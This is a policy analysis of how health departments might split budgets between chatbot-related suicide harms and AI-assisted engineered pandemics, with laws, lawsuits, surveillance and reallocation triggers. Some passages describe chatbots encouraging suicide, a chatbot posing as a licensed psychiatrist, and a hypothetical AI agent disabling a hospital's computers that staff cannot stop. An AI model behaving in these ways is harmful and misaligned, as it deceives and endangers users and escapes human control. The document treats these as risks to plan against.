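COVID-19 had similar effects around the world, and childhood vaccination rates fell in many countries. In *The Uptake of and Access to Expanded Program for Immunization Services*, managers in South Africa's Free State province say that illness, deaths and transfers to COVID-19 work worsened existing staff shortages. One described clinics with only two professional nurses on duty. In *Stakeholders’ perspectives on barriers to and facilitators of school-based HPV vaccination*, a health official recalls that staff stopped testing and tracing for sexually transmitted infections, and that syphilis was later "out of control". The study also describes a school vaccination program that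 shut down for a year.

The emergencies themselves caused these losses, so they are an argument for preparedness as well as a warning about crowding out. Preparation takes a little from routine services every year, while an emergency for which nobody prepared takes a great deal, but rarely. Suppose that a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and would displace 30% of a department's routine work for two years:

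0.01 × 0.30 × 2 = 0.006, or 0.6% of a year's routine work

With these invented numbers, a preparedness program that displaced 1% of routine work every year would displace more of that work than it could save, even if it worked perfectly. The case for the program would have to rest on the deaths it prevented in the pandemic itself.

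## Choosing measures for one risk or for both

A department that can't afford two programs will look for measures that reduce both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. Supporters of a measure also have a reason to say it does both, because two aims give them two possible sources of money, but often the aims have only the word "AI" in common.

An agency can test such a claim by asking which deaths or injuries the measure would prevent in each case, and at which step. A factory that makes seasonal influenza vaccine passes because it prevents winter deaths by protecting old people before they are exposed to the virus, and in a pandemic it could switch to the new strain and protect everyone the same way. A system that collects reports of suicides linked to chatbots fails. It could prevent suicides by showing which products respond badly, but it would not detect a pathogen, and nobody can name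 another step at which it would stop an epidemic.

A measure that reduces both risks may still be a poor use of money. Suppose that spending $100,000 on a shared measure prevents 0.10 expected deaths from chatbots and 0.02 from epidemics, or 0.12 in total. If spending the same amount on a crisis counsellor would prevent 0.15 expected deaths, the agency should hire the counsellor, even though this does nothing about epidemics.

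### Measures against chatbot harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It has four main parts:

- **Disclosure.** A company must say that its companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- **Suicidal users.** A company may not offer the chatbot at all without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details.
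- **Minors.** If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps against sexual content.
- **Reports.** From July 2027, companies must report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention in the state health department.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

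The law covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some game characters and simple voice assistants. The definition probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as products sold as companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) supports this broad scope. It found no meaningful policy difference between "AI companions" and ordinary chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design.

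SB 243 would prevent a suicide mainly at the moment when a user mentions it. The number of lives saved by referrals would be:

Lives saved = referrals to people in danger × share who contact the service × share of those whom the contact saves

As an invented example, if 5% of 50,000 chatbot referrals to crisis lines led to contact, and one life was saved per 1,000 contacts, the referrals would save 2.5 lives. Studies of telephone crisis lines have found that many callers feel less suicidal by the end of the call, but there is little evidence on how many chatbot users ever call. According to OpenAI's figures, few teenagers use ChatGPT long enough in one sitting to see the break reminder, though those who do may need it most.

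The yearly reports won't be enough to show whether the law works. Companies must give the number of referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, and the law forbids them to include anything else. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have required two different counts: how often the company detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject.

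Losing the number of suicidal users detected matters a great deal, because the number of referrals alone doesn't show how many of those users were never referred. Suppose one company detects 1,000 suicidal users and refers 600 of them, while another detects 600 and refers them all. Both will report 600 referrals. The final law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not let them include the measurements in their reports.

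The California Department of Public Health plans to use the reports to publish the type and frequency of the guidance that chatbots give, and to review the data for further policy recommendations, according to its *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025). It also expects to learn more about the "scope and nuances" of suicide-related problems on these platforms, which is optimistic given what the reports will contain. The department may get the most from the reports by comparing the written protocols and asking clinicians which are weakest. Maryland's health department opposed a similar duty as outside its expertise, but suicide prevention staff can compare protocols.

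The department made this announcement on November 24, 2025, the day before the popular chatbot company Character.AI removed minors' access to its AI companions. Officials recognized that losing a chatbot might upset some young users. They pointed families to the 988 crisis line, the state's youth suicide prevention campaign, and BrightLife Kids and Soluna, two free services that offer coaching and have procedures for emergencies.

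This was a sensible response and it cost little, because the services already existed. It could have prevented harm at the specific point when a distressed teenager lost one source of support and needed another, but it is not known whether it did. The closure also gave researchers an unusual opportunity, because one company withdrew a product from a whole age group on a known date. The department could have compared teenagers' crisis line calls and emergency department visits before and after that date, with young adults as a comparison group, but it did not announce such a study.

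California has since gone further with a law signed on September 10, 2026, and named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law, which OpenAI supported, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Unlike a hotline number, an alert could bring in an adult who can help in person. But it could also discourage teenagers from confiding in the chatbot, or endanger those whose parents are the source of their distress. A trial that phased in the alerts could show which effect is larger.

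**Pennsylvania's complaint system** works later, after somebody has noticed a problem. Governor Josh Shapiro launched a formal process for complaints about chatbots in February 2026. *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, recounts that the state sued Character.AI's owner on May 1. A state investigator had opened an account and talked to a character named Emilie, whose profile said "Doctor of psychiatry". According to the lawsuit, Emilie offered to assess the investigator for depression and gave an invalid Pennsylvania medical license number. Character.AI replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer.

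The lawsuit is evidence that a state can use its existing medical licensing laws against a chatbot. It is weaker evidence for the complaint system, because the published allegations rest on what an investigator found by testing the product. Complaints also can't show how common a harm is, for the same reason that press reports can't, but they can tell researchers where to look. In 1999, 15 voluntary reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies led American officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine. Studies then confirmed a risk of about one case per 10,000 babies. Pennsylvania's system could be just as useful if someone follows up the complaints with studies.

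Lawsuits by families can also make companies careful, but they have produced few rulings. Moen's (2026) *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court filings published by an app company, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of late October 2026. Character.AI had settled cases and was in bankruptcy, which limits what the threat of damages can achieve.

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) proposes that regulators treat companion chatbots more like medicines and cars. New products would need approval before launch, companies would have to report harms and patterns of use, and an agency could recall a dangerous product until the company fixed it. No American agency has this power over companion chatbots. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device only if its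 makers intend a medical use, whereas Bernstein would base regulation on the software's effect on health.

Recalls suit software well. Carmakers already repair some defects by sending a software update to every vehicle, and a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature in the same way. Bernstein notes that manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily because they know the regulator could order them to. If a foreign company ignored a recall order, app stores could remove its products.

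The evidence for all this comes from other industries, and the approval step may be much harder for chatbots than for cars. Bernstein would require companies to show that a product does not encourage excessive use or displace human relationships. A trial of a few months could measure use and loneliness, but showing that a chatbot doesn't harm children's social development would take years, by which time the company would have replaced it. For minors, such a requirement could amount to a ban. Bernstein accepts that existing proposals to bar minors from these chatbots work as recalls, and replies that companies could bring back a redesigned product. California is trying something similar with a temporary ban on making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*).

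A recall also takes the product away from people it helps. Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of participants, all students, said that the companion chatbot Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These were users' own accounts, with no comparison group, but similar accounts make up much of the evidence of harm. A regulator should therefore prefer to recall a specific feature, such as a chatbot's pleas for the user not to leave, and remove a whole product only when no repair works.

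### Measures against engineered pandemics

A health agency runs few of the measures that would stop someone from making a pathogen, but most of those that would limit the damage afterwards.

**Screening DNA orders** belongs to the first group. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA or similar material, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, and a small number of companies make the complex pieces. A company that checks its customers and their orders can stop an attack before anybody has a virus to release. This is probably the earliest step at which a simple commercial rule could prevent deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts thought that mandatory screening and better-protected AI models would together cut the yearly risk by about two-thirds in one scenario. This estimate is a judgement, as nobody has counted the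 attacks that screening has prevented.

In the United States, screening of DNA orders is mostly voluntary. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends making it mandatory for all American suppliers and restricting imports from foreign suppliers that don't meet the same standard. It also recommends that suppliers assess what a piece of DNA would do, because comparing orders with a list of known threats works less well for new threats. It suggests that the government might compensate companies for the cost of screening.

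IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Partial coverage can work as long as attackers don't know which suppliers screen. If attackers choose at random, 80% of their first orders go to a supplier that screens, but that share could fall to zero if a list of suppliers that don't screen became public.

Big Think reports that a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would require screening, with audits and fines. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Union has proposed its own rules. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has signed an open letter asking American policymakers to make screening mandatory. A state health department can also write to legislators, and it can require its own laboratories and grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that screen. National agencies have somewhat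 more power. The US health department writes the American voluntary guidance, and the CDC and the agriculture department jointly regulate laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens.

**Early detection** is work that health agencies do themselves. It prevents deaths at the step between the first infections and widespread transmission, provided that somebody acts on the warning. During COVID-19, studies found the virus in wastewater four to seven days before clinical cases surged. If infections double every three days, a response that starts that much earlier faces far fewer of them:

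4 days: 2^(4/3) ≈ 2.5 times fewer

7 days: 2^(7/3) ≈ 5 times fewer

Those studies tested for a known virus. Detecting a new pathogen requires metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one pathogen. It costs much more than the targeted tests that the CDC's wastewater system mainly uses. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put federal investment in that system at about $500 million between 2021 and 2024, for a system that covers around 47% of the population. That is roughly $3 per person covered, but covering each additional person will cost more, because the system began with large urban treatment plants and has yet to reach many small towns.

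Much of the American problem is organizational. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) describes a system in which about 3,000 state, local and other health departments collect data, the states share it with the CDC voluntarily, and separate federal departments monitor livestock and wildlife. GAO convened 18 experts, who said that nobody has the authority to direct surveillance across these agencies and suggested a leadership group covering human and animal health. GAO did not assess which of the experts' ideas would work. It also reported that, as of January 2025, agencies had not implemented 83 of its recommendations on public health emergencies.

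An agency with little money could start with doctors' reports. Officials and experts told GAO that surveillance still depends on "astute clinicians" who notice something odd and telephone the health department, sometimes before the electronic systems show anything. A county can make sure that somebody answers those calls at night. Existing systems also need to be kept working. HealthDay's *Breakdown In Federal Health Tracking Leaves U.S. Vulnerable To Outbreaks, Pandemics* (2026) reports that updates to nearly half of the CDC's regularly updated databases stopped or were delayed in 2025. Restoring those updates would probably be cheaper than building an AI-enabled warning network, and it would help against natural outbreaks whether or not anyone engineers a virus.

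**Laboratory capacity** lets doctors find infected people in time to isolate them. South Korea and the United States detected their first COVID-19 cases on the same day, but South Korea was soon running about 20,000 tests a day and avoided a national lockdown during its first outbreak. American university laboratories could have made working tests, but for weeks federal rules kept them from using their own tests on patients without emergency authorization, while a manufacturing fault spoiled the CDC's test. Legal limits therefore caused part of the shortage, and an agency can fix that cheaply by agreeing on emergency rules in advance. In 2025 another panel of experts gave GAO nearly 100 suggestions for improving testing, including a national strategy that assigns responsibilities.

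**Protective equipment and medical countermeasures** prevent deaths after an epidemic starts. A good respirator filters airborne particles whatever virus they carry, so it should work against an engineered virus that existing vaccines do not match. Vaccines and drugs take longer to develop. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to fund prototypes for the virus families most likely to cause an epidemic. They also propose a reserve of private companies that would lend their factories and computers in an emergency, modeled on an arrangement under which airlines provide aircraft to the US military. Only national governments can pay for these programs on the necessary scale. State and local departments store masks, train people to fit them and deliver vaccines.

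### Measures that might serve both

People often propose five measures as useful against both kinds of risk. The table applies the test to each.

| Measure | How it could prevent chatbot injuries | How it could prevent epidemic deaths | Real overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals products that respond badly, so companies can fix them | Alerts authorities to someone seeking help with a weapon | The legal duty to report, but little else |
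| Staff who understand AI | They spot weak safeguards and misleading company data | They judge whether a new model changes the threat | Large for one or two posts |
| Independent testing of models | Finds dangerous answers before or soon after release | Finds models that could help an attacker | Access, methods and security, but not the questions |
| Crisis communication | Directs people in distress to help | Persuades people to isolate, get tested and get vaccinated | Staff, contacts and public trust |
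| Power to obtain company data | Lets researchers measure harm and test safeguards | Might help investigators trace an attack | The statute, with different rules for each use |

Incident reporting for everyday harms overlaps little with reporting for catastrophic risks. Under SB 243, companies will first report in July 2027 on what happened in 2026, so a failure in January 2026 could take 18 months to appear in the data. Reports that late may be acceptable for studying suicide referrals but would be useless for stopping an attack. A health department can publish statistics on suicide referrals, while a report that someone is trying to make a virus has to go quickly and confidentially to the police or a security agency. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend mandatory incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, and Bernstein recommends it for companion chatbots. One law could require both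 kinds of report, but it would need a different channel for each.

Staff who understand AI help prevent deaths only by improving a department's decisions, so the department should name those decisions before it creates the post. The same person could explain to the suicide prevention team why a chatbot behaves differently in another company's app, and to the pandemic team why a high score on a biology test may not translate into laboratory skill. But that person couldn't replace a psychiatrist or a virologist, so after one or two such posts, the department would probably gain more from another specialist on one of the two problems.

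Independent testing seems most likely to serve both aims. In either case, testers need access to the model, a way to repeat each question many times, experts to grade the answers and a company that will act on the results. Findings about one risk can also improve tests for the other. Cantor and colleagues found chatbots less cautious about suicide through the developer interface than on consumer websites, so anyone testing whether a model helps with dangerous biology should check both routes.

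The tests have less in common. A good suicide-risk test would follow long conversations with someone who seems increasingly desperate. A good biosecurity test would measure how much the model adds to what a person could already do, and the testers would have to keep parts of the results secret. A model could pass either test and fail the other. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want biosecurity tests before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and a federal body to set the standards. They suggest the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is outside the health department. A health agency could ask the center to test for suicide risk too and supply the clinicians who write the cases. Testing for both risks has to continue after release because companies keep changing their products.

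The same press officer can handle crisis communication for both risks, using the same list of schools and clinics, but has to learn two kinds of message. Advice about suicide has to avoid details that could prompt imitation, whereas advice about an epidemic needs detail and frequent updates. How a department handles one risk also affects whether people trust it on the other. CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*, a summary of GAO's findings, reports the experts' warning that people who distrust health agencies are less willing to take part in surveillance, which leaves the data incomplete. If a department had exaggerated the danger of chatbots, fewer people might listen when it announced an outbreak.

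A power to obtain company data would be very valuable for measuring harm from chatbots, because the studies that could do so depend on usage records. Its value against an epidemic is less clear. An AI company's records might show who had asked about a pathogen and help investigators identify the pathogen, but police can usually get such records with a warrant. The two uses also need opposite privacy rules, because a study of chatbots should hide users' identities from the researchers, while investigators tracing an attack need to know who the user was. One broad power for both uses might give health officials access to private conversations they don't need, and discourage suicidal people from talking to anyone.

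### Harm reduction

Much of the work on chatbots is a form of **harm reduction**, which lowers the damage from a product or habit without banning it. The standard example is giving clean needles to people who inject drugs. They may keep using drugs, but they are less likely to catch HIV. Similarly, seat belts make crashes less deadly without stopping anyone from driving.

For chatbots, harm reduction includes crisis referrals, reminders to take a break and settings that make a chatbot less flattering. It suits a product that helps some users and harms others, especially when many users have no therapist. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from a think tank that takes money from technology companies, argues that a ban would cut young people off from support available at any hour. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for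 Children* (2026) instead proposes better parental controls, which can reflect differences between families. Bernstein answers that minors routinely get around such controls and that companies have little reason to enforce them.

Both could be right, because parental controls may work well for a twelve-year-old with attentive parents and badly for an isolated teenager who is most at risk. That is a reason to also build protections into the chatbot that don't depend on a parent. Harm reduction still allows a regulator to remove a product altogether when there is no safer version to offer, such as when a company can't make its chatbot stop encouraging suicide.

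Harm reduction works less well against engineered pandemics. Needle exchanges and seat belts improved as people saw which deaths continued and made adjustments, but agencies cannot wait for several pandemics to show them how to improve a safeguard. Attackers will also look for a way around any protection, whereas drug users have good reason to accept a clean needle. An imperfect safeguard would still be extremely valuable if it cut the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1% to 0.1%.

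Some pandemic safeguards resemble harm reduction because they keep a useful product available. DNA screening lets scientists keep buying DNA, and an AI company can give verified researchers more help with biology than it gives anonymous users. But the aim of these safeguards is to deny certain people the product completely, not to make their use of it safer. Masks, tests and vaccines come closer to the original idea of harm reduction because they reduce the damage from an outbreak that prevention has failed to stop.

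Harm reduction could help with loss of control only when people can still reverse the failure, such as when an AI system disables a hospital's computers for a week.

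## Dividing staff and money, and when to change the division

The main federal preparedness grant to American health departments, called Public Health Emergency Preparedness, was worth $735 million in 2026. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* lists 62 recipients, including all 50 states and four large cities or counties. They spend the money on laboratory testing, disease surveillance and emergency management, among other things.

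For 2027 the president asked Congress for $350 million, less than half as much. NACCHO (2026), the association of local health departments, notes that the request isn't binding and that Congress largely rejected similar cuts for 2026. The table compares the request with the bill the House Appropriations Committee approved in June, using figures from NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026).

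| Federal budget line, in $ millions | 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House committee's bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness grant to health departments | 735 | 350 | 750 |
| Hospital preparedness | 307 | 0 | 70 |
| Public health infrastructure and staff | 360 | 260 | 370 |
| Block grant for states' own prevention priorities | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| National Violent Death Reporting System | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
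| Mental health services | 2,823 | 1,489 | 2,790 |

The House committee would add $15 million to the main preparedness grant but cut $237 million from hospital preparedness. The violent death reporting system, which could start collecting information about chatbots, would keep the same budget under either plan.

Congress has not yet decided. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health bill on November 16. Agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which House leaders proposed on December 8, would extend that law to March 19, 2027. The same bill has full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for health, according to the House Appropriations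 Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026).

A stopgap funding bill mostly continues last year's funding, but its standard terms forbid new activities and require agencies to spend grant money slowly, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*. The CDC would therefore have trouble starting a grant for chatbot harms before Congress passes a full budget, even if everyone agreed it should.

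These decisions could easily matter more than how a state spends its own AI budget. If the federal government divided the preparedness grant by population alone, the invented state of 6 million people would get about $13 million at the 2026 level and $6 million under the president's request. The state could not make up that $7 million difference by dividing its $1 million AI budget differently.

### Money that cannot move

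A health director can't simply move money from one problem to the other. Damōn Chaplin, Minneapolis's health director and the president of NACCHO, told senators in April that federal money is "largely tied to a specific disease or programmatic function". In *FY2027 Appropriations for Programs at the Department of Health and Human Services*, Chaplin (2026) also describes a cycle in which money arrives during a crisis and disappears afterwards. He was asking for a larger budget, so he had a reason to stress the problem, but the 2003 smallpox program had shown how much trouble tied money can cause.

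The restrictions start in Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats every item with a dollar amount as a separate program, and the committee expects federal agencies to explain any proposal to move money between programs. States then decide how much of their grants to pass on to counties. According to Chaplin, some pass on nothing, and the CDC does not publicly track where the money goes.

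For a state department, this means that an epidemiologist on the preparedness grant can't spend half the week on chatbots, however useful that would be. The director can still choose preparedness work that provides skills and equipment with other uses. Trust for America's Health describes how Washington state used the grant to plan and rehearse delivering emergency medical supplies. In the 2023 wildfire season, the state used the same system to send out air cleaners within 24 hours of an order. It had bought the air cleaners with state money.

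Some grants are more flexible. Minneapolis used its federal infrastructure grant to hire staff for community mental health, the greatest need in its local assessment. The prevention block grant also gives states a good deal of choice, but the president and the House committee want to end it. Departments therefore have little money they could move between AI risks, and they may soon lose some of it.

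Late federal payments also force health departments to lay people off, according to an official of the association of state health departments interviewed in *White House budget would imperil already-strained public health system* (McGill, 2026). A director should therefore avoid using the least reliable grant to pay the only person who understands a risk.

### Three ways to divide a budget

The simplest rule is to divide the money in proportion to expected deaths. It is easy to explain and requires officials to write down their estimates, but any error in those estimates carries over into the budget. The two officials who read the same evidence reached different totals, so they would divide the money differently. One estimated 26 deaths a year from chatbots and 9 from an engineered pandemic, and would give chatbots about $740,000 of every $1 million. The other estimated 4 and 37, and would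 give chatbots about $100,000.

This rule also doesn't account for whether the money would achieve anything. A health department that followed it could spend most of its budget on preventing loss of control over AI, where it has almost nothing useful to buy.

Dividing the money **by marginal value** avoids this, because each dollar goes wherever it would prevent the most harm. The two rules agree only when doubling the spending on either problem would prevent the same share of its deaths. Marginal value is the right rule in principle, but it requires even more information than the first rule, because officials must estimate the effect of each program as well as the size of each problem. Hardly anyone has measured those effects.

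Choosing the program with the highest estimate also creates a bias. If a department compares ten programs using rough estimates, the top program probably ranks first partly because its estimate was too high, and it will probably do less than expected. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as estimates get rougher, so it is a particular danger for programs that address rare catastrophes.

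A third approach gives each risk **a guaranteed minimum** and puts the rest where extra staff or money is expected to do the most good. The minimums protect the department if its estimates are badly wrong, and they keep staff in place who would notice the error. A department with one pandemic planner can add a second within months, but a department with none must first find out what a planner should do.

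Minimums also have drawbacks. They keep money in a program after better uses appear, and officials may set them to please two teams rather than to prevent deaths. A defensible minimum funds the smallest amount of work that would be useful by itself, such as one person who tests chatbots and knows whom to call about the results. When estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, as they do here, minimums are probably worthwhile despite these drawbacks. The case for minimums would weaken if somebody measured how well the programs work.

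### Dividing $1 million

Suppose the invented state has $1 million a year for AI risks. It reserves $400,000 for chatbot harms and $300,000 for preparing for engineered pathogens, and leaves $300,000 unassigned. Maryland estimated that three staff cost $400,000, so the reserved money would pay for three people to work on chatbot harms and two on pathogen preparedness.

Assume, as before, that chatbots cause 9 suicides a year in the state and that AI adds 9 expected deaths a year from engineered pandemics. The department estimates what each further $100,000 would achieve. All numbers in this table are invented.

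| Next money spent | On chatbot harms | Deaths prevented a year | On engineered pathogens | Expected deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | Train school nurses and crisis workers to ask about chatbots | 0.06 | Sequence samples from patients with unexplained severe infections | 0.05 |
| Second $100,000 | Test more of the apps that local teenagers use | 0.04 | Rehearse a deliberate release with hospitals and police | 0.03 |
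| Third $100,000 | Investigate complaints | 0.02 | Store more respirators | 0.02 |

The department assigns the open money in three steps:

1. The first $100,000 goes to training nurses and crisis workers, because 0.06 is the highest figure.
2. The second goes to sequencing, at 0.05.
3. The third goes to testing apps, at 0.04.

Chatbots end up with $600,000 and preparedness with $400,000.

If the catastrophe is ten times more likely than assumed, every figure for engineered pathogens rises tenfold, to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all the open money goes to preparedness. If it is ten times less likely, the figures fall to 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002, and all the open money goes to addressing chatbot harms.

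| Chance of the catastrophe | Preparedness, with minimums | Preparedness, in proportion to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | $300,000 | $91,000 |
| As estimated | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Ten times higher | $600,000 | $909,000 |

The chance of a catastrophe rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. Spending on preparedness rises tenfold if the agency divides money in proportion to expected deaths, but only doubles if it sets minimums.

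The department also doesn't need to know the exact probability, because its decision changes at only three points. Preparedness gets none of the open money if the probability is below 0.4 times the original estimate, $100,000 from 0.4 to 1.33 times, $200,000 from 1.33 to 3 times, and all of it above 3 times. Two officials who disagree about whether the right multiple is 0.5 or 1.2 don't need to settle the question, since both would give preparedness $100,000.

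What if the department can't tell which of the three cases is true, and thinks them equally likely? Marginal value then depends on the average:

(0.1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3 = 3.7

That is above 3, so all the open money should go to preparedness, even though chatbots would get most or all of it in two of the three cases. This result depends entirely on giving the worst case a one-in-three chance. If the department gave the worst case a 10% chance and the original estimate a 60% chance, the average would be 1.63, and $100,000 would stay with chatbots. Officials should therefore focus their discussion on how likely the worst case is.

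The minimums can increase expected deaths. Suppose that the catastrophe really is ten times more likely, and that the last $100,000 reserved for chatbots prevents 0.08 deaths a year but would prevent 0.15 if the department moved it to preparedness. Keeping the minimum then results in 0.07 more expected deaths a year, or about one every 14 years. A department may well accept this increase as insurance against having misjudged the catastrophe, but it should make that choice knowingly.

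The example leaves out natural outbreaks. A laboratory that can identify an engineered virus can also identify a natural one, and a natural pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has a much larger expected toll in the state, about 210 deaths a year by the earlier rough calculation. If the extra work prevented more than twice as many deaths from natural outbreaks as from engineered ones, preparedness would get all the open money even at the original estimate. The department should count the benefit against natural outbreaks only where its main preparedness grant doesn't already pay for the same work.

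### A county with one spare post

A county with only one spare staff position can't divide its budget in $100,000 steps, but it can reserve some of that person's time for each kind of risk. Of about 220 working days a year, it might reserve 30 for the outbreak plan, including one exercise with the nursing homes, and 30 for teaching school nurses and crisis workers to ask about chatbot use. The other 160 days would go to whatever work does the most good, which may not involve AI. The person should work on each task in a block of several weeks.

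A tenfold change in the chance of an engineered pandemic would change the county's plan less than the state's. If the risk rose, the county might run a second exercise and check that its nursing homes have enough masks. If the risk fell, the 30 days would still be worth keeping, because the county needs an outbreak plan for measles and influenza.

If a preparedness grant pays for the whole post, the county may not be able to count the chatbot training as grant work. It could instead charge only the preparedness days to the grant and pay for the rest itself. It should also train a second person in the basics so that it doesn't lose all its knowledge of both risks when one employee leaves.

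### Panjabi's triggers

A department that has divided its budget still needs to know when to change the division. Raj Panjabi argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) for deciding this in advance, by pairing a specific, observable event with a specific action.

Panjabi's example is from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars within days. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger was sustained transmission from person to person, a rule that guarded against overreaction as well as neglect. Health officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years and found no unexpected increase, so Panjabi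 advised waiting.

For AI and biology he proposes watching for three things:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. He wants independent evaluators to test models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. He wants watermarks and tracing for biological design tools.
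- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He wants wider screening by DNA suppliers, by laboratories that clients operate remotely and on machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

A chatbot's answer to a dangerous biology question would not count. This is sensible because test scores were a poor predictor of novices' success in the laboratory trial.

The actions are less convincing than the triggers. Independent testing and tracing are mostly ways to detect that a trigger has occurred, so governments would need them beforehand. The wording is also loose enough that people could disagree about whether the first condition has already been met, since novices with AI have beaten experts on some difficult biology problems at a computer. A state health department couldn't carry out any of the three actions itself. It needs numerical triggers for moving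 its own staff and money.

### Eight triggers for a state department

The first four concern everyday harm from chatbots.

| Trigger | Who watches | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot use is at least 1.5 times as common among self-harm patients as among similar patients with other injuries, for two quarters in a row | The injury epidemiologist, using emergency department questions | $100,000 of open money pays for a study of whether chatbot use or distress came first |
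| An app popular with local teenagers directly answers over 10% of the riskiest questions about suicide | The suicide prevention specialist, who repeats the tests every three months | The specialist spends two weeks reviewing the answers and, if they are dangerous, alerting the company, the attorney general and schools |
| A large company withdraws a companion chatbot from minors | The crisis line manager | Two staff members help the crisis line for a month, and the epidemiologist compares emergency visits before and after |
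| A large, well-designed study finds no meaningful rise in suicide attempts among heavy users | The injury epidemiologist | The open money spent on chatbots goes to preparedness or general suicide prevention |

The other four concern catastrophic risks.

| Trigger | Who watches | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trial finds that AI makes novices at least five times as successful | The preparedness lead | $100,000 of open money moves from chatbots to preparedness |
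| Police or federal officials confirm that someone used AI in a serious attempt to make a dangerous pathogen | The department's contact with the police | All the open money goes to preparedness for six months |
| An AI agent disables a hospital's or laboratory's computers, and staff can't stop it within a day | The hospital emergency coordinator | Two preparedness staff spend a month helping hospitals rehearse working without computers |
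| DNA screening becomes mandatory, and independent testers find the leading AI models hard to misuse | The department's legislative officer | The open money spent on preparedness moves to chatbots |

Evidence supports some of these thresholds. Forecasters said the fivefold result would double their estimates of the risk, which would move $100,000 in the $1 million example. In one scenario, experts expected mandatory screening and better-protected models to cut the risk by two-thirds. That would lower the multiple to about 0.32, below the point at which preparedness loses its share of the open money. The other thresholds are guesses to revise after a year's experience.

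Requiring two quarters in a row prevents some false alarms. Suppose chance alone pushes the emergency department figure above the threshold in 5% of quarters. A trigger that needed only one quarter would go off by mistake about once every five years. If the quarters are independent, a trigger that needed two in a row would do so about once a century (0.05 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.01 a year). Waiting for the second quarter adds a three-month delay, which is acceptable for starting a study but not for responding to an epidemic.

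The list of triggers leaves out clusters of unexplained severe infections because they should activate the ordinary outbreak plan, whether or not anyone suspects AI. None of the triggers lowers either minimum.

Someone must also have the authority to act. Ige and Fakuade's decision framework for public health executives covers who is accountable for approving, escalating and suspending a system, and who can decide to pause it. It concerns AI software that agencies use themselves, so it does not help them compare chatbot deaths with pandemics, but its questions about accountability also apply to triggers for changing the division. The person watching the triggers should report to one named executive, who has perhaps ten days to move the money or explain in writing why not.

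Ige and Fakuade's framework would apply directly if the department used AI to search emergency records for mentions of chatbots. Under it, the department would test the tool on local data, have epidemiologists review its alerts, and check whether its accuracy declined over time. Without these checks, a change in how nurses write their notes could look like a rise in chatbot harm.

### A fixed review date

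Triggers cover only the events that someone anticipated, so a department should also review the whole division on fixed dates, such as the first weeks of March and September, even if nothing seems to have happened.

Annual budgeting is too slow to keep up with AI. Officials typically start writing a budget months before the year begins, so some of its assumptions are about 18 months old by the end of that year. Forecasts about AI can go out of date faster than that, as they did for the virology test.

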